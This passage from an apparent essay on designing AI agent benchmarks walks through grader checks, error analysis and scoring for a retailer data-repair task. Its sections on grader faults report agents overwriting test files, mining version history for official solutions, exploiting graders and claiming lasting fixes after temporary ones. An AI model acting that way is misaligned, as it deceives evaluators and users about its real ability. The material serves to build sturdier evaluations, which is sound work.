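Success rates can also be multiplied across the minutes of a task. If an agent had the same small chance of failing in every minute, its success rate would halve each time the task grew by the length of its 50% time horizon, and its 80% horizon would be about 32% of its 50% horizon. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were roughly 55 minutes for the 50% horizon and 20 minutes for the 80% horizon, close to the predicted 18. This looks like good evidence that long tasks are just chains of short ones.

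An agent that always passes half of the 55-minute tasks and always fails the other half has a 50% success rate at 55 minutes. Its failures come from particular obstacles, so the success rate alone can't show that failures come from bad luck that builds up with time. The high agreement among repeated attempts in METR's data suggests that a good deal of failure follows this all-or-nothing pattern.

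*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) uses METR's repeated runs to study how the risk of failure changes during a task. It lists five things that can bias the answer: correlated runs, the way researchers choose how many runs to do, errors in the human times, filtering tasks by their results, and the mix of tasks. It also says that whether tasks of different lengths begin in comparable ways is an empirical question. At the retailer, they may well begin differently. In a three-hour repair, the agent could spend the first hour reading about the system and face all the dangerous decisions at the end, while in a one-hour repair it could reach them after ten minutes.

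The evaluator should therefore treat the product as a prediction and run complete trials to test it. Suppose 94 of 200 complete trials succeed, or 47%, with a margin of error of about 7 points. This result would rule out the 34% for an agent that never tries again. It would be consistent with both the second row of the table and the 45% for an agent that notices everything but retries badly. The transcripts can distinguish these two explanations because they show how often the agent went back to subgoal 2 and whether it had first noticed a difference in the figures.

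## Scoring the work and closing shortcuts

Estimates of difficulty depend on the grader. If the grader passes agents that deliver wrong totals, the evaluator will conclude that checking the retailer's figures is easy. Hierarchical task analysis (HTA) records the feedback for each operation, which can serve as a first draft of the grader.

### Turning feedback into checks

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the fault that stopped the nightly job also removed 2% of the rows from the summary table, so a rebuilt report shows £225,400 instead of the correct £230,000. The evaluator can write one check for each subgoal and others for the criteria that apply throughout.

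| Part of the analysis | Feedback that shows success | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Establish what the report should contain | Finance would accept the stores, dates and definitions | The report has a row for every open store and the right date, and counts sales as finance does |
| 2. Find the fault | The cause accounts for the missing report | The handover note names the planted fault, or another cause that stops the job when the grader recreates it in a healthy copy |
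| 3. Repair it | The report exists and the next one will arrive without help | In a fresh copy of the repaired system, with new sales and the clock moved forward, the job produces the next report |
| 4. Check the figures against the source | The totals match the till records, or the agent can explain the difference | Each store's total is within £1 of the grader's own record, or the note gives the right reason and amount for the difference |
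| 5. Hand over | Finance has the report and an account of what changed | The report is in finance's folder, and the changes listed in the note match the changes in the system |
| Other data stay intact | Nothing outside the repair has changed | Tables that the repair doesn't need are the same before and after |
| Payment details stay private | The agent never reads them | The access log shows no query to that table |

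The check for subgoal 3 uses a fresh copy with new sales so that an agent can't pass by typing in last night's figures. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025), which tests whether agents can replicate AI research papers, takes a similar precaution. It copies the agent's code to a clean machine, runs it there and counts only the results of that run.

An agent that never looks at the figures passes the check for subgoal 4 whenever the summary table is intact. Rows must be missing from the table for a pass to be evidence that the agent checked the figures, so the evaluator has to design the environment and the check together. The tolerance also has to be tight enough to reject the wrong total, which a 2% margin would accept.

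A program can compare totals, but it can't easily judge whether a note explains a difference, so the evaluator probably needs a language model with a rubric for that. Anthropic suggests using a separate model call for each quality being graded, letting the model answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, and comparing its verdicts closely with those of experts. The best model judge that Starace and colleagues tried reached an F1 score of 0.83 against human experts, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That may be good enough for an average over thousands of small judgements, but it is risky when one judgement decides whether the agent passes. The retailer's grader should therefore leave as little as possible to the model, for example by extracting the amount from the note and comparing it with the true difference.

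### What a passed check is evidence for

Designers of educational tests use a method called evidence-centred design to connect scores with the claims people base on them. Mislevy and Riconscente (2005), in *Evidence-Centered Assessment Design*, compare its reasoning to that of a court case. A witness saw the defendant driving a red car shortly after somebody stole one. This supports the claim that the defendant stole the car, but the defendant may have borrowed a different red car from a friend that day. The court needs a reason to connect the evidence to the claim, and it has to consider other explanations.

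Mislevy and Riconscente recommend working out this argument before writing any tasks. For the retailer, the argument about checking figures could have three parts:

- The claim is that the agent can tell right totals from wrong ones in a data system it has never seen.
- The evidence is that it corrects or reports the missing £4,600 when the summary table is incomplete, and raises no false alarm when the table is intact.
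- The task is a situation that gives the agent a chance to produce this evidence. The system needs a damaged table and an independent source, and the request must not mention either.

Evidence-centred design specifies these parts in a student model, an evidence model and a task model. A fourth model, the assembly model, covers the number and kinds of tasks the test needs, much like the coverage frame described earlier. Task analysis belongs in the preparatory stage, where the designer studies how people do the work. *ECBD* (2024) adapts the framework to language model benchmarks.

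The designer also lists the skills a task requires besides the one being tested. If the retailer's database uses an obscure query language, an agent may fail subgoal 4 because it can't write the query, even though it knows which tables to compare. The evaluator can supply a manual for the language, measure query writing separately, or use a more widely used database. Shortcuts make passes hard to interpret too, because an agent may have succeeded without the skill being tested.

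*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* proposes a one-page record that helps evaluators find missing checks. It has four fields:

1. The represented activity is the kind of work the benchmark stands for.
2. The tested setting covers the materials, the tools, the agent's role and the point in the workflow where it starts.
3. The required work product is what the work must leave for the next person or system.
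4. The evaluated result is the part of that product that the score checks.

The evaluator compares the required product with the evaluated result to find requirements that the score doesn't check. If the task materials or the benchmark's own claim state such a requirement, the omission is an evaluation gap, and the evaluator should add a check or narrow the claim. If an analyst only inferred the requirement from how such work is usually done, the omission is a scope boundary. The score is then still valid for the benchmark's own claim but doesn't support a broader one.

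The retailer's claim includes correct figures, so a grader that doesn't check them has an evaluation gap. If finance directors usually sign such reports, but neither the request nor the claim mentions a signature, leaving it out is a scope boundary.

One task in APEX-SWE, a benchmark of software engineering work, requires the agent to write a script that uploads a local file of users, users.csv, to a storage service. Six tests check that the script runs and puts a correctly formatted, non-empty file in the right place. None compares the uploaded rows with users.csv, so a script could upload the wrong rows and still pass.

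The researchers wrote three wrong scripts. One uploaded five invented users, another uploaded only the first row, and the third scrambled every email address. All three passed all six tests, as did the correct solution. After the researchers added one check that compared the uploaded rows with the file, the correct solution still passed and the three wrong scripts failed.

The researchers then read the tests for all 25 public tasks of this type. In 12 tasks, the tests checked everything in the main output that the source data determined. In ten they checked only some of it, and in three they checked none of it. An agent could therefore alter source content and still pass in 13 of the 25 tasks. The researchers inferred this from the test code for 11 of the 13 and confirmed it for the other two by running incorrect scripts. One of those scripts never contacted the ticketing system whose records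 it was supposed to archive. It uploaded a file with only column headings, reported that it had archived zero tickets, and passed all 14 tests.

These judgements seem fairly reliable. Two researchers who coded the tasks separately agreed on 21 of 25. After they clarified the definitions, a third researcher agreed with the final codes on all 25, though these were the same tasks that had prompted the clarifications.

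The gaps were mostly in tasks with many records. Of the 13 tasks with gaps, 11 produced collections of records, while ten of the 12 fully checked tasks produced a single record or value. In one of the 13, the tests compared customers' health scores with counts in the agent's own report but never checked those counts against the source. The retailer's sales report is also a collection, and a grader that compared it only with the summary table would make the same mistake.

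### How graders fail and how agents take advantage

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is based on faults like these. One part covers task validity, which means an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Another covers outcome validity, which means the grader reports success if and only if the agent has completed the task. The rest covers how developers report results. The paper assessed ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven, problems with outcome validity in seven, and weaknesses in reporting in all ten.

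Their best-known example is an agent that does nothing. In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service, 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The right response is to refuse and leave the database unchanged. An agent that returns an empty reply also leaves the database unchanged, so it scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

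The retailer's suite could have the same fault. In a quarter of its 20 cells, the agent lacks some information and should ask for it or report that it doesn't know. If the suite has one task per cell and the grader checks only whether the agent does either of these, an agent that asks finance about everything and repairs nothing would score 25%. The grader should also require whatever work the agent could safely do without the missing information.

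Zhu and colleagues also found faults with other causes. In SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, agents could overwrite the test files and score 100% without completing any task. CVE-Bench, a security benchmark, counted an attack as successful if a certain command appeared in a log, although the command might never have run. This raised scores by 32.5 percentage points. Graders can also score agents too low. In OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the browser section, which lowered one agent's score there by 28 points.

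The checklist has three rules for graders that compare states. The grader should accept every state that a successful agent could reach. It should examine both the parts of the system that the agent had reason to change and the parts it didn't. The correct state should be complicated enough that an agent can't reach it by a trivial change. The retailer's checks follow the second rule by comparing unrelated tables, and the third by requiring a total for each store.

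Agents do exploit such faults. For *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) had language models review 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. On the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, they found deliberate exploits in 24% of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 passed and 73% of those that the newer Fable 5 passed. The figure then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1 and to zero for GPT-6 Astra. Many of the exploits involved the project's version history, which still contained the official solution.

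These figures reflect the test setup as well as the model. The runs differed in whether agents could reach the internet or the version history, so Luo and colleagues don't attribute the recent fall to better-behaved models. The rates they report on the Terminal-Bench benchmark ranged from zero to 13%. They also cite METR's 2025 finding that OpenAI's o3 exploited the grader in 30.4% of runs on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another. Agents may have been able to see the scoring code in the first set, which could explain part of the difference.

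Some researchers plant shortcuts in tasks and measure how often agents use them. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which adds optional shortcuts to machine-learning tasks, between 20.8% and 76.1% of final solutions used one, depending on the model. Rates from planted shortcuts don't measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and they can exclude other kinds of cheating. For example, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) detects only visits to the places where it has planted something, so its rates are a lower bound.

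In the runs that *BenchShield* (2026) analyses, agents did legitimate work before they exploited the grader. Inspecting the starting environment and checking the final answer can both miss an exploit that happens partway through a run, so the evaluator also needs a record of the run itself.

### Searching for passes without the work

To find weaknesses in the grader, the evaluator can ask whether an agent could earn the score for each subgoal without achieving that subgoal. The Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA), a method from ergonomics, can help the evaluator think of ways this might happen. It starts from an HTA and classifies each of the smallest steps as an action, retrieval of information, a check, a selection or communication. Each class has its own list of possible errors, and the five lists contain 24 errors in total. For every error that seems credible,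 the analyst records its consequences, whether the worker could recover from it, how likely and serious it is, and what might prevent it.

To test a grader, the evaluator assumes that the agent has made the error and asks whether the agent would still pass. The table applies some of SHERPA's error types to the retailer's checks.

| Error type | What a wrong agent does | Would the checks catch it? |
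|---|---|---|
| Action: operation incomplete | Types in last night's figures and leaves the job broken | Yes, because the next report doesn't arrive |
| Retrieval: information incomplete | Finds one wrong past report when there are three | No, because no check covers past reports |
| Check omitted | Never compares the totals with anything | Only when rows are missing |
| Right check on wrong object | Compares the report with the summary table it came from | Only when rows are missing |
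| Selection: wrong choice | Trusts an out-of-date note about refunds | Only when the note leads to a wrong explanation |
| Communication: wrong information | Claims in the note to have compared every store, but compared none | No, because the claim leaves no trace in the final state |

The table shows two gaps. The evaluator can close the first by comparing the agent's list of wrong reports with the true list. The grader has to compare the note with the transcript to close the second.

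There is some evidence that SHERPA finds real errors. In *Using SHERPA to Predict Design-Induced Error on the Flight Deck*, Harris, Stanton and colleagues trained eight graduate engineers to predict pilots' errors during an automatic landing. Together, the eight predicted 52 of the 57 types of error that pilots reported in a survey, and only four that no pilot reported. Their individual predictions had an average validity of about 0.6, compared with about 0.9 for the pooled predictions. It would therefore help to have several people go through the retailer's tree separately and combine their lists. The pooled result may be somewhat inflated, though, because many of the survey's questions came from the same task analysis that the engineers used.

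SHERPA also covers only mistakes and has no category for an agent that deliberately looks for the answer key. The evaluator has to add questions about whether the agent could read or change the grader's record, whether an earlier trial left anything behind, and whether the grader opens the agent's files in a way that would run code inside them. *BenchShield* found this last weakness repeatedly.

After this review, the evaluator can test the grader with agents whose correct score is known in advance:

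1. Run an empty agent that does nothing. It should fail every task, including those where the right response is to leave something alone.
2. Run a random agent that issues random commands and guesses every answer. If the grader asks only whether past reports were wrong, a guess will be right half the time. If it asks which three of the last 30 reports were wrong, a random choice of three will be right once in 4,060 attempts.
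3. Write a script for each wrong agent in the SHERPA review. Each should fail the check for the subgoal it skips.
4. Run a correct solution and at least one other that takes a different route. Both should pass.
5. Ask a capable agent to pass without doing the work, and read the transcripts of any runs that succeed.
6. Fix the faults and repeat all the runs, since a stricter check may now reject a correct solution.

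The fifth step can find many weaknesses. Luo and colleagues describe an earlier project that used agents to attack 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks and found that 16% could be exploited using the task description alone. Another agent then strengthened the graders, while a third made sure that honest solutions still passed. On KernelBench, a test of writing fast code for graphics chips, the attackers' success rate fell from 62% to zero. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) also used pilot runs to find shortcuts. Its designers now keep the test data away from the agent being tested and have a separate agent calculate the score with standard code.

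Blocking one exploit may not be enough. Luo and colleagues describe a case in which a repair removed a hidden test from the version history but left a readable copy elsewhere. The old exploit failed when repeated, but one of seven new attempts found the other copy. A few clean runs are also weak evidence. If none of ten independent attempts accesses the answer, the true access rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 clean attempts, the limit falls to about 3%.

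### Shortcuts and routes nobody foresaw

An agent that passes a test in an unexpected way may have taken a shortcut or found a valid solution. Anthropic warns that agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't anticipate, so an evaluator who treats every unexpected approach as cheating will penalize competent agents.

An evaluator can judge an agent's route by asking whether it would exist in the real workplace and whether taking it demonstrates what the score is meant to measure. Suppose an agent discovers that every store manager emails a daily total to the accountant, and uses those emails to check the report. The evaluator had forgotten about the emails, but a real retailer could easily have them, and using them takes good judgement. The evaluator should accept this route, and update the grader if the grader rejects the result.

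Another agent finds a finished report that the evaluator left behind while testing the task. No such file would exist at the retailer, where the report is missing. The evaluator should discard the trial, delete the file and run the task again. The official solutions in SWE-Bench Pro's version histories are a similar case. Programmers often consult a project's history, but it doesn't contain the fix for a bug that is still open.

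A third agent finds that the stock department's system makes its own copy of the sales report, and sets up a nightly transfer of that copy to finance. If the figures are right and the transfer is reliable, the retailer may be satisfied. This result is evidence that the agent can restore reports, but not that it can diagnose faults. The evaluator has to decide which ability the score should measure. If it is diagnosis, the evaluator can remove the stock department's copy from future versions of the task.

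Luo and colleagues call a pass "unearned" if it doesn't reflect the intended ability. They call it a violation only if there is also evidence of a concrete exploit, of the agent's intent, and of a connection to the score. One agent passed after putting its tests in a new file, although the rubric required an existing one. The pass was unearned, but nothing suggested that the agent was trying to deceive the grader. Neither kind of pass should count towards a score for ability. Violations should also be reported separately, because the retailer would want to know if an agent tends to fake results. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) scores correctness by recomputing the answer and scores integrity separately, using logs.

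*Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests how reliably agents repair computer systems, found that some agents deliberately substituted a temporary recovery for a lasting repair. An agent at the retailer could do the same with the sales report by starting the job by hand and saying it had fixed the fault, but the check on the next night's report would catch this.

Reviewers don't always agree on whether a run earned its pass. Two of Luo's colleagues reviewed 39 runs and agreed on 34. Anthropic's test for a good task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. If the finance director and the database administrator disagree about the stock department's copy, the evaluator should settle the question before scoring any more trials.

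### Scoring subgoals or the outcome

A grader can give credit for each subgoal or only for the complete result. PaperBench is one of the most detailed examples of the first approach. For each of 20 papers, Starace and colleagues worked with one of the original authors on a rubric that breaks the replication into a tree of requirements. Together, the rubrics have 8,316 requirements at the lowest level, and a judge marks each of these as pass or fail. The score for any higher requirement is the weighted average of the scores directly below it.

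The tree resembles an HTA without plans, but its stop rule is different. The designers divided each requirement until they thought an expert could check it in under 15 minutes. This rule suits a grader better than dividing until the risk of failure is small, because it is based on how hard the work is to judge. However, writing the rubric for each paper took several weeks.

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) divides the replication of social science studies into three stages: gathering information and data, planning and running the analysis, and interpreting the results. Its 39 studies have 3,128 checkpoints. The final verdict is only a yes or no on whether the new results met the criteria for a successful replication, which they did in 20 studies. An agent that always answered yes would therefore get 51% of the verdicts right without replicating anything.

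The checkpoints also help to locate failures. The agents could design and run analyses but struggled to find new data. A single average could hide this, because only 86 of the 3,128 checkpoints concern finding data on the web. If every checkpoint counted equally, an agent that failed all 86 could still score 97%. Similarly, two agents at the retailer may both fail every complete repair, one because it can't find the fault and the other because it never checks the figures. Both would get an outcome score of zero, while subgoal scores would show the developers what to improve.

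Partial credit doesn't predict complete success very well. A cheaper version of PaperBench judges only whether the agent's code looks right, without running it. Scores for OpenAI's o1 on the two versions had a correlation of 0.48.

Partial credit can also reward the wrong behaviour. The next table scores two agents, using the severity scores from the task analysis (8, 5, 4, 10 and 2) as weights. The first agent reports £225,400 as the correct total. The second finds the fault, realises that it can't repair it safely, and tells finance that the report is still missing.

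| Agent | Subgoals passed | Weighted score | Score if only complete success counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers wrong figures | 1, 2, 3 and 5 | 66% | 0% |
| Finds the fault and stops | 2 | 17% | 0% |

The retailer would much rather have the second agent, because a missing report can't lead it to order the wrong stock. Yet the first agent scores far higher under partial credit, and the two score the same if only complete success counts. The evaluator needs to count harmful results separately, such as wrong figures that the agent presents as right.

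TheAgentCompany, the benchmark that simulates a business, combines both kinds of scoring. Each task has checkpoints worth points, and an agent that earns every point gets full marks. Any other agent gets half the share it earned, so one with four of five points scores 40% instead of 80%. This makes complete success worth more, but it doesn't change the order of two agents that both fall short. The agent with wrong figures would still score higher, 33% to 9%.

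There are three other objections to scoring subgoals. The first is that it can penalise sound but unusual methods, especially in open-ended work. One remedy is to give full credit for a subgoal whenever the final state shows that the agent didn't need it, unless the claim itself includes that subgoal.

Checkpoints can also reveal the solution, so the agent should normally see only the request. Starace and colleagues likewise hide their rubrics from the agents. But hiding checks can be unfair. Anthropic mentions tasks in which METR told agents to reach a certain score but the grader required them to exceed it, so agents that followed the instructions did worse. The retailer's request should therefore state that the figures must be correct and other data must stay intact. The evaluator can keep secret how the grader checks this and which trap the system contains.

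Developers may also train agents on subgoal scores. If a convincing diagnosis earns points, an agent could learn to write one in every note, whether or not it has found the fault. Agents can game outcome scores too, but subgoal scores give them more separate checks to satisfy without finishing the job. An outcome gate reduces this incentive because the agent gets no credit towards its main score until the final state passes every essential check. The evaluator can still record the subgoals to see where the agent failed. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), which extends this kind of test to other sciences, reports both the share of tasks with a score above 90% and the average partial score.

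A gate won't help if the agent has memorised the answers, so the evaluator can invent new stores, dates and faults, and also keep some structural variants for the final test. If an agent trained on the old versions passes 90% of them and 50% of equally difficult new ones, the 50% better predicts how it would do at a retailer it has never seen.

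## Testing whether the analysis is reliable and worth its cost

An evaluator who follows the whole procedure makes hundreds of judgements, such as where to divide a subgoal, how serious a failure is and which situations can arise. Another evaluator might judge differently and build a different test of the same job, so an agent's score would depend partly on who did the analysis.

### How well analysts agree

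In the late 1990s, Stanton and Young tested whether popular ergonomics methods give consistent and correct results (*What price ergonomics?*). They trained eight people in each method, had them analyse a car radio-cassette player, and compared their predictions with what 30 users did. Reliability is how closely repeated results agree, and validity is how close they are to the truth, so a method that keeps giving the same wrong answer is reliable but not valid.

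| Method | Reliability | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical task analysis (HTA) | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| SHERPA, the error-prediction method | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Interviews | 0.45 | −0.11 |
| Keystroke-level model, which predicts how long a routine task takes | 0.92 | 0.77 |

A value of 1 would be perfect. HTA had the lowest reliability of all the methods tested. The figure appears to compare each person's first analysis with one they made two weeks later, so each person's two analyses barely agreed. Agreement between different analysts wasn't acceptable either.

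An evaluator may well do better than the study's analysts, who were beginners with a few hours of training. The study also scored HTA on its predictions, although HTA mainly produces a description. The keystroke-level model predicts a single number, which is easier. But most people who write agent benchmarks have never done an HTA, so they probably resemble the beginners more than a professional ergonomist.

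Analysts also can't rely on their own impression of the method. In Stanton and Young's *Is Utility in the Mind of the Beholder?*, nine engineering students tried 11 methods and rated HTA among the more consistent. The paper also includes a survey of professional ergonomists, and none of the 18 who replied cited evidence that their methods were reliable or valid.

Training helps to some extent. Annett describes a study in which students analysed how to paint a door or make a cup of tea. They did poorly, particularly at constructing the hierarchy. Students with better training produced better analyses, but these still had problems. Professionals' work varies too. In a survey that Annett cites, only half of the analyses gave a stop rule, and the most insightful ones came from the analysts with the most experience.

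Annett suggests that the best evidence for HTA may be that people have kept using it for 30 years, but this is weak evidence because people also stick with methods they are used to. Better evidence has been slow to arrive. Stanton (2016), in *On the reliability and validity of, and training in, ergonomics methods*, reviewed methods books from roughly the previous 15 years and found very little change in how they report reliability and validity. Baber and Young (2021), in *Making ergonomics accountable*, still think the field has much to do.

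Results are better for at least one method that builds on HTA, Task Analysis for Error Identification (TAFEI). It combines an HTA with diagrams of a device's possible states to find actions that would put the device into an unwanted state. In *Validating task analysis for Error Identification*, Stanton and Baber report that the method's validity is acceptable, as is its reliability when people repeat the analysis. They also developed the method, so an independent test would be more convincing. Still, analysts may well agree more when they have a specific question to answer about each step.

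### What disagreement does to a benchmark

Suppose two analysts agree on the retailer's five subgoals but not on which matter most. One thinks wrong figures are the main danger and writes 20 tasks about checking figures and 10 about finding the fault. The other does the reverse.

| | Fault tasks passed | Checking tasks passed | Score with 10 fault and 20 checking tasks | Score with 20 fault and 10 checking tasks |
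|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 50% | 63% | 77% |
| Agent B | 70% | 75% | 73% | 72% |

The retailer would choose agent B after the first test and agent A after the second, although neither agent has changed. More trials wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because each score is accurate for the tasks in its suite.

Some disagreements between analysts don't affect the score. One analyst may put "find a trustworthy source" under checking the figures, and another may put it under establishing what the report should contain, but both may then write the same tasks. It therefore makes more sense to compare the situations each analyst would test than the shapes of their trees.

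Dominguez and colleagues recommend the kappa statistic for comparing how two people classify interview material, because it allows for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two analysts separately decide whether each of 100 situations belongs in the retailer's test. Each accepts 70, and they make the same decision about 80. By chance they would both accept 49 and both reject 9, so $p_e$ is 0.58 and $\kappa$ is about 0.52, which is much weaker agreement than the 80% figure suggests.

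### Double analysis and outside review

Comparing two independent analyses also gives a rough estimate of how many situations both analysts missed. Suppose the first analyst lists 40 situations and the second lists 35, with 28 on both lists. The second analyst has found 28 of the first one's 40, or 70%. If the second analyst also found 70% of all situations, the total is 35 / 0.7 = 50. The two lists together contain 47, so both analysts missed about three. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many marked ones turn up in the next catch.

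The estimate assumes that the analysts miss things independently. If both interview the same administrator, both will miss whatever the administrator forgot to mention, and the true number of gaps will be larger than the estimate. They should interview different people where possible and not discuss the work until both lists are complete. Dominguez and colleagues advise people who classify interview material to practise on 20 to 50 excerpts, discuss their differences and clarify the definitions before classifying the rest. They also advise keeping the original classifications after settling disagreements. An evaluator who can't do two full analyses could repeat only the riskiest part, which at the retailer is checking the figures.

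Practitioners can then review the resulting tasks. In *OfficeTown*, Wei, Ying and colleagues (2026) had language models play the staff of simulated organisations and turned some of the assignments that arose into benchmark tasks. A language model drafted the scoring criteria, and a separate model-based review checked them. Seventy-one experts from eight professional fields also reviewed 1,051 candidate tasks and 32,274 criteria.

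The experts looked for missing inputs, leaked answers, unnecessary restrictions and valid solutions that a criterion would reject. They also rated how important each criterion was, and when they lacked the expertise to judge something, they recorded that instead of approving it. They recommended 3,842 changes, or about one for every eight criteria.

The final benchmark has 406 tasks and 4,836 criteria. Experts gave feedback on 394 of the tasks, and only a model reviewed the other 12. Wei and colleagues adapted tasks and criteria after the experts had finished, without another round of human review, so an expert may not have seen the final wording. Measuring how far experts agree would require at least two of them to review the same tasks separately, because the number of recommendations doesn't measure agreement. If reading a criterion takes two minutes, one pass through all 32,274 takes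 nearly 1,100 hours, so it would be sensible to have a second expert review only a sample.

In this kind of review, experts are better at finding faults in the tasks than at noticing missing tasks. If no simulated employee receives sales figures in the wrong currency, the experts see no task about currencies and have no particular reason to think of one. An independent second analysis is more likely to fill such a gap.

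### The hours and what they buy

In the study with nine students, HTA took more than three hours to learn and more than three hours to apply to the car radio. A questionnaire took less than 20 minutes to learn and less than 20 minutes to apply. The retailer's data system is far more complicated than a radio, so applying HTA to it would take much longer.

Dominguez and colleagues give enough detail to estimate the hours for a small cognitive task analysis (CTA). The next table shows this estimate, assuming that three administrators each give the three interviews described earlier and two analysts then write up the decisions, difficulties and cues.

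| Work | Basis | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 2.5 to 5 hours for each administrator | 7.5 to 15 |
| Transcription | 4 to 6 hours for each recorded hour | 30 to 90 |
| Analysis | Two people full-time for one to two weeks | 80 to 160 |
| Total | | About 118 to 265 |

The interviews take about 6% of the time. Speech recognition could now do most of the transcription, which would reduce the total to between 88 and 175 hours. A second independent analysis would roughly double the total. A full cognitive work analysis (CWA) would take far longer, between three months and a year.

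To decide whether a method is worth its cost, Stanton and Young propose a simple formula:

$$U = vG - C$$

Here $v$ is the method's validity, $G$ the value of making a good choice instead of an average one, and $C$ the cost of using the method. In their example, a good software design is worth \$500,000 more per year than an average one, and the assessment costs \$100,000. Using the keystroke-level model gives a net gain of \$284,500 in the first year. With the validity measured for HTA, the same calculation gives a loss of \$6,000.

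An evaluator can apply the formula to the finished test. Suppose that choosing a good agent over an average one is worth £200,000 a year to the retailer, and that analysts cost £60 an hour. The full 118 to 265 hours would cost about £7,000 to £16,000. To pay for itself within a year, the analysis would have to raise the validity of the test by between 0.035 and 0.08, for example from 0.40 to 0.48. That is a modest improvement, and it would only have to be a tenth as large if ten similar companies shared the benchmark. However, nobody seems to have measured whether task analysis improves an agent benchmark.

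### Giving the analysis to a language model

If a model could do the analysis, most of the cost would disappear. In *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models*, Wray, Kirk and Laird (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as an expert in cognitive task analysis. The model read a description of a puzzle, then followed a fixed series of prompts to describe the starting state and the goal, define the possible actions, review and correct its own work, suggest moves to avoid, and write test cases. The researchers translated the result by hand for Soar, a reasoning program that then searched for solutions.

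All the puzzles were versions of one problem, such as measuring out six quarts of water with a four-quart pail and a nine-quart pail. One version gave the size of one pail in quarts and the other in gallons. GPT-4's step-by-step analysis converted the units correctly and was detailed enough for Soar to use, while an analysis from a single prompt did not account for the different units. The review steps accounted for much of the improvement. In another version, the model's advice on which moves to avoid reduced Soar's search from over two million decisions to about 15,000.

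The model did worst at writing test cases, which is the step an evaluator needs most. It never proposed awkward cases, such as two pails of the same size. It also often advised against reducing the amount of water in a pail, although most interesting versions of the puzzle require pouring water away. Wray and colleagues generally ran each condition once, so it is unclear how much the analysis would vary between runs.

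*KRAIL* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to help estimate how often people make mistakes in high-risk work. Four agents describe the task, its context, the thinking it requires and the time limits. The model then matches the description to categories in a US nuclear regulator's data on human error, and an expert corrects the match before the system looks up an error rate. This takes about 100 seconds per case, much less time than a PhD student needed.

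Its accuracy is harder to judge. Xiao and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top five suggestions. By that measure, the model found the right influence on performance in 78% of cases about unfamiliar situations when it had five worked examples. Where adding the four agents changed whether that answer was right, it corrected the answer in 43% of cases and made it wrong in 57%. Experts checked the reference answers, but a language model had helped prepare them.

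Neither paper compares a model's breakdown of a job with one by human analysts. Both used models from 2024, which are far less capable than current ones, so the results are a poor guide to what a model could do now. More recently, though, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, which is a reason for caution.

A model might leave out exactly the situations that similar models handle badly. If a model treats pouring water away as always wrong, it won't write a task that requires it, and an agent based on that model will never be tested on the task it would fail.

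Suppose there are 100 situations at the retailer and an agent would fail in 30 of them. A human analyst overlooks 20 situations, but the omissions are unrelated to the agent's weaknesses, so they include about six of its failures. The agent then fails about 24 of the remaining 80, or 30%, which is its true failure rate. A model also overlooks 20 situations, but the agent would fail in 15 of them, so it fails only 15 of the remaining 80, or 19%. Both test suites cover 80% of the situations, but the one based on the model's analysis understates the agent's failure rate.

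This may not happen in practice. A model that is only analysing the job might easily list "compare the report with an independent source" and still skip that check in the middle of a repair. An evaluator can test for shared blind spots by having models from two different families analyse the same job, then using a human analysis to find what each missed. An agent built on each model then attempts tasks based on all the omissions. If each agent does worst on the situations its own model overlooked, the blind spots carry over from analysis to performance. If both agents fail the same tasks, the families may share a blind spot, or those tasks may simply be hard.

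Running the same model ten times is no substitute for a person's independent analysis, because ten nearly identical analyses could all miss the same thing. It seems reasonable to let a model write the first draft or act as a second analyst, as long as at least one person has listed the situations without seeing the model's list.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to compare an agent benchmark built by task analysis with one built in the usual way. In the nearest parallel, Stanton and Baber's *Error by design* found that SHERPA and TAFEI both predicted people's errors in using a vending machine better than unstructured judgement did. This suggests that systematic analysis can find weak points that an experienced person's guess would miss, but it doesn't show that the same is true for agents or that the resulting test would be better.

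A direct comparison could work as follows:

1. Choose one kind of work, such as repairing nightly data jobs, and find eight companies that will supply records of past failures. Two companies are open to both teams, and the other six stay hidden.
2. Give each team the same claim to test, 1,000 hours of staff time, the same hours with the same practitioners, and the same budget for trial runs. One team uses task analysis, and the other collects and writes tasks as benchmark developers usually do.
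3. Have each team predict how often a chosen agent will pass each of its tasks before anyone runs the agent on them.
4. Run the same 12 agents, with the same harness, on both suites and on 60 real failures recreated in copies of the hidden companies' systems. Engineers from those companies judge the repairs without knowing which agent made them.

The team that uses task analysis has to do it within its 1,000 hours, so it will probably build fewer tasks. The teams need equal access to practitioners because otherwise any advantage could come from talking to practitioners rather than from the analysis.

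| Measure | How to take it | Result that would count against task analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Outside experts list situations from the hidden companies' records, then match tasks to the list without knowing which team wrote them | The usual suite covers as much of the list |
| Predicted difficulty | The average gap between predicted and actual pass rates, compared with the gap from predicting the suite's average for every task | The usual team's predictions improve on the average by as much |
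| Shortcuts | A third team spends equal time attacking 20 random tasks from each suite | The third team can exploit as many tasks in the task-analysis suite |
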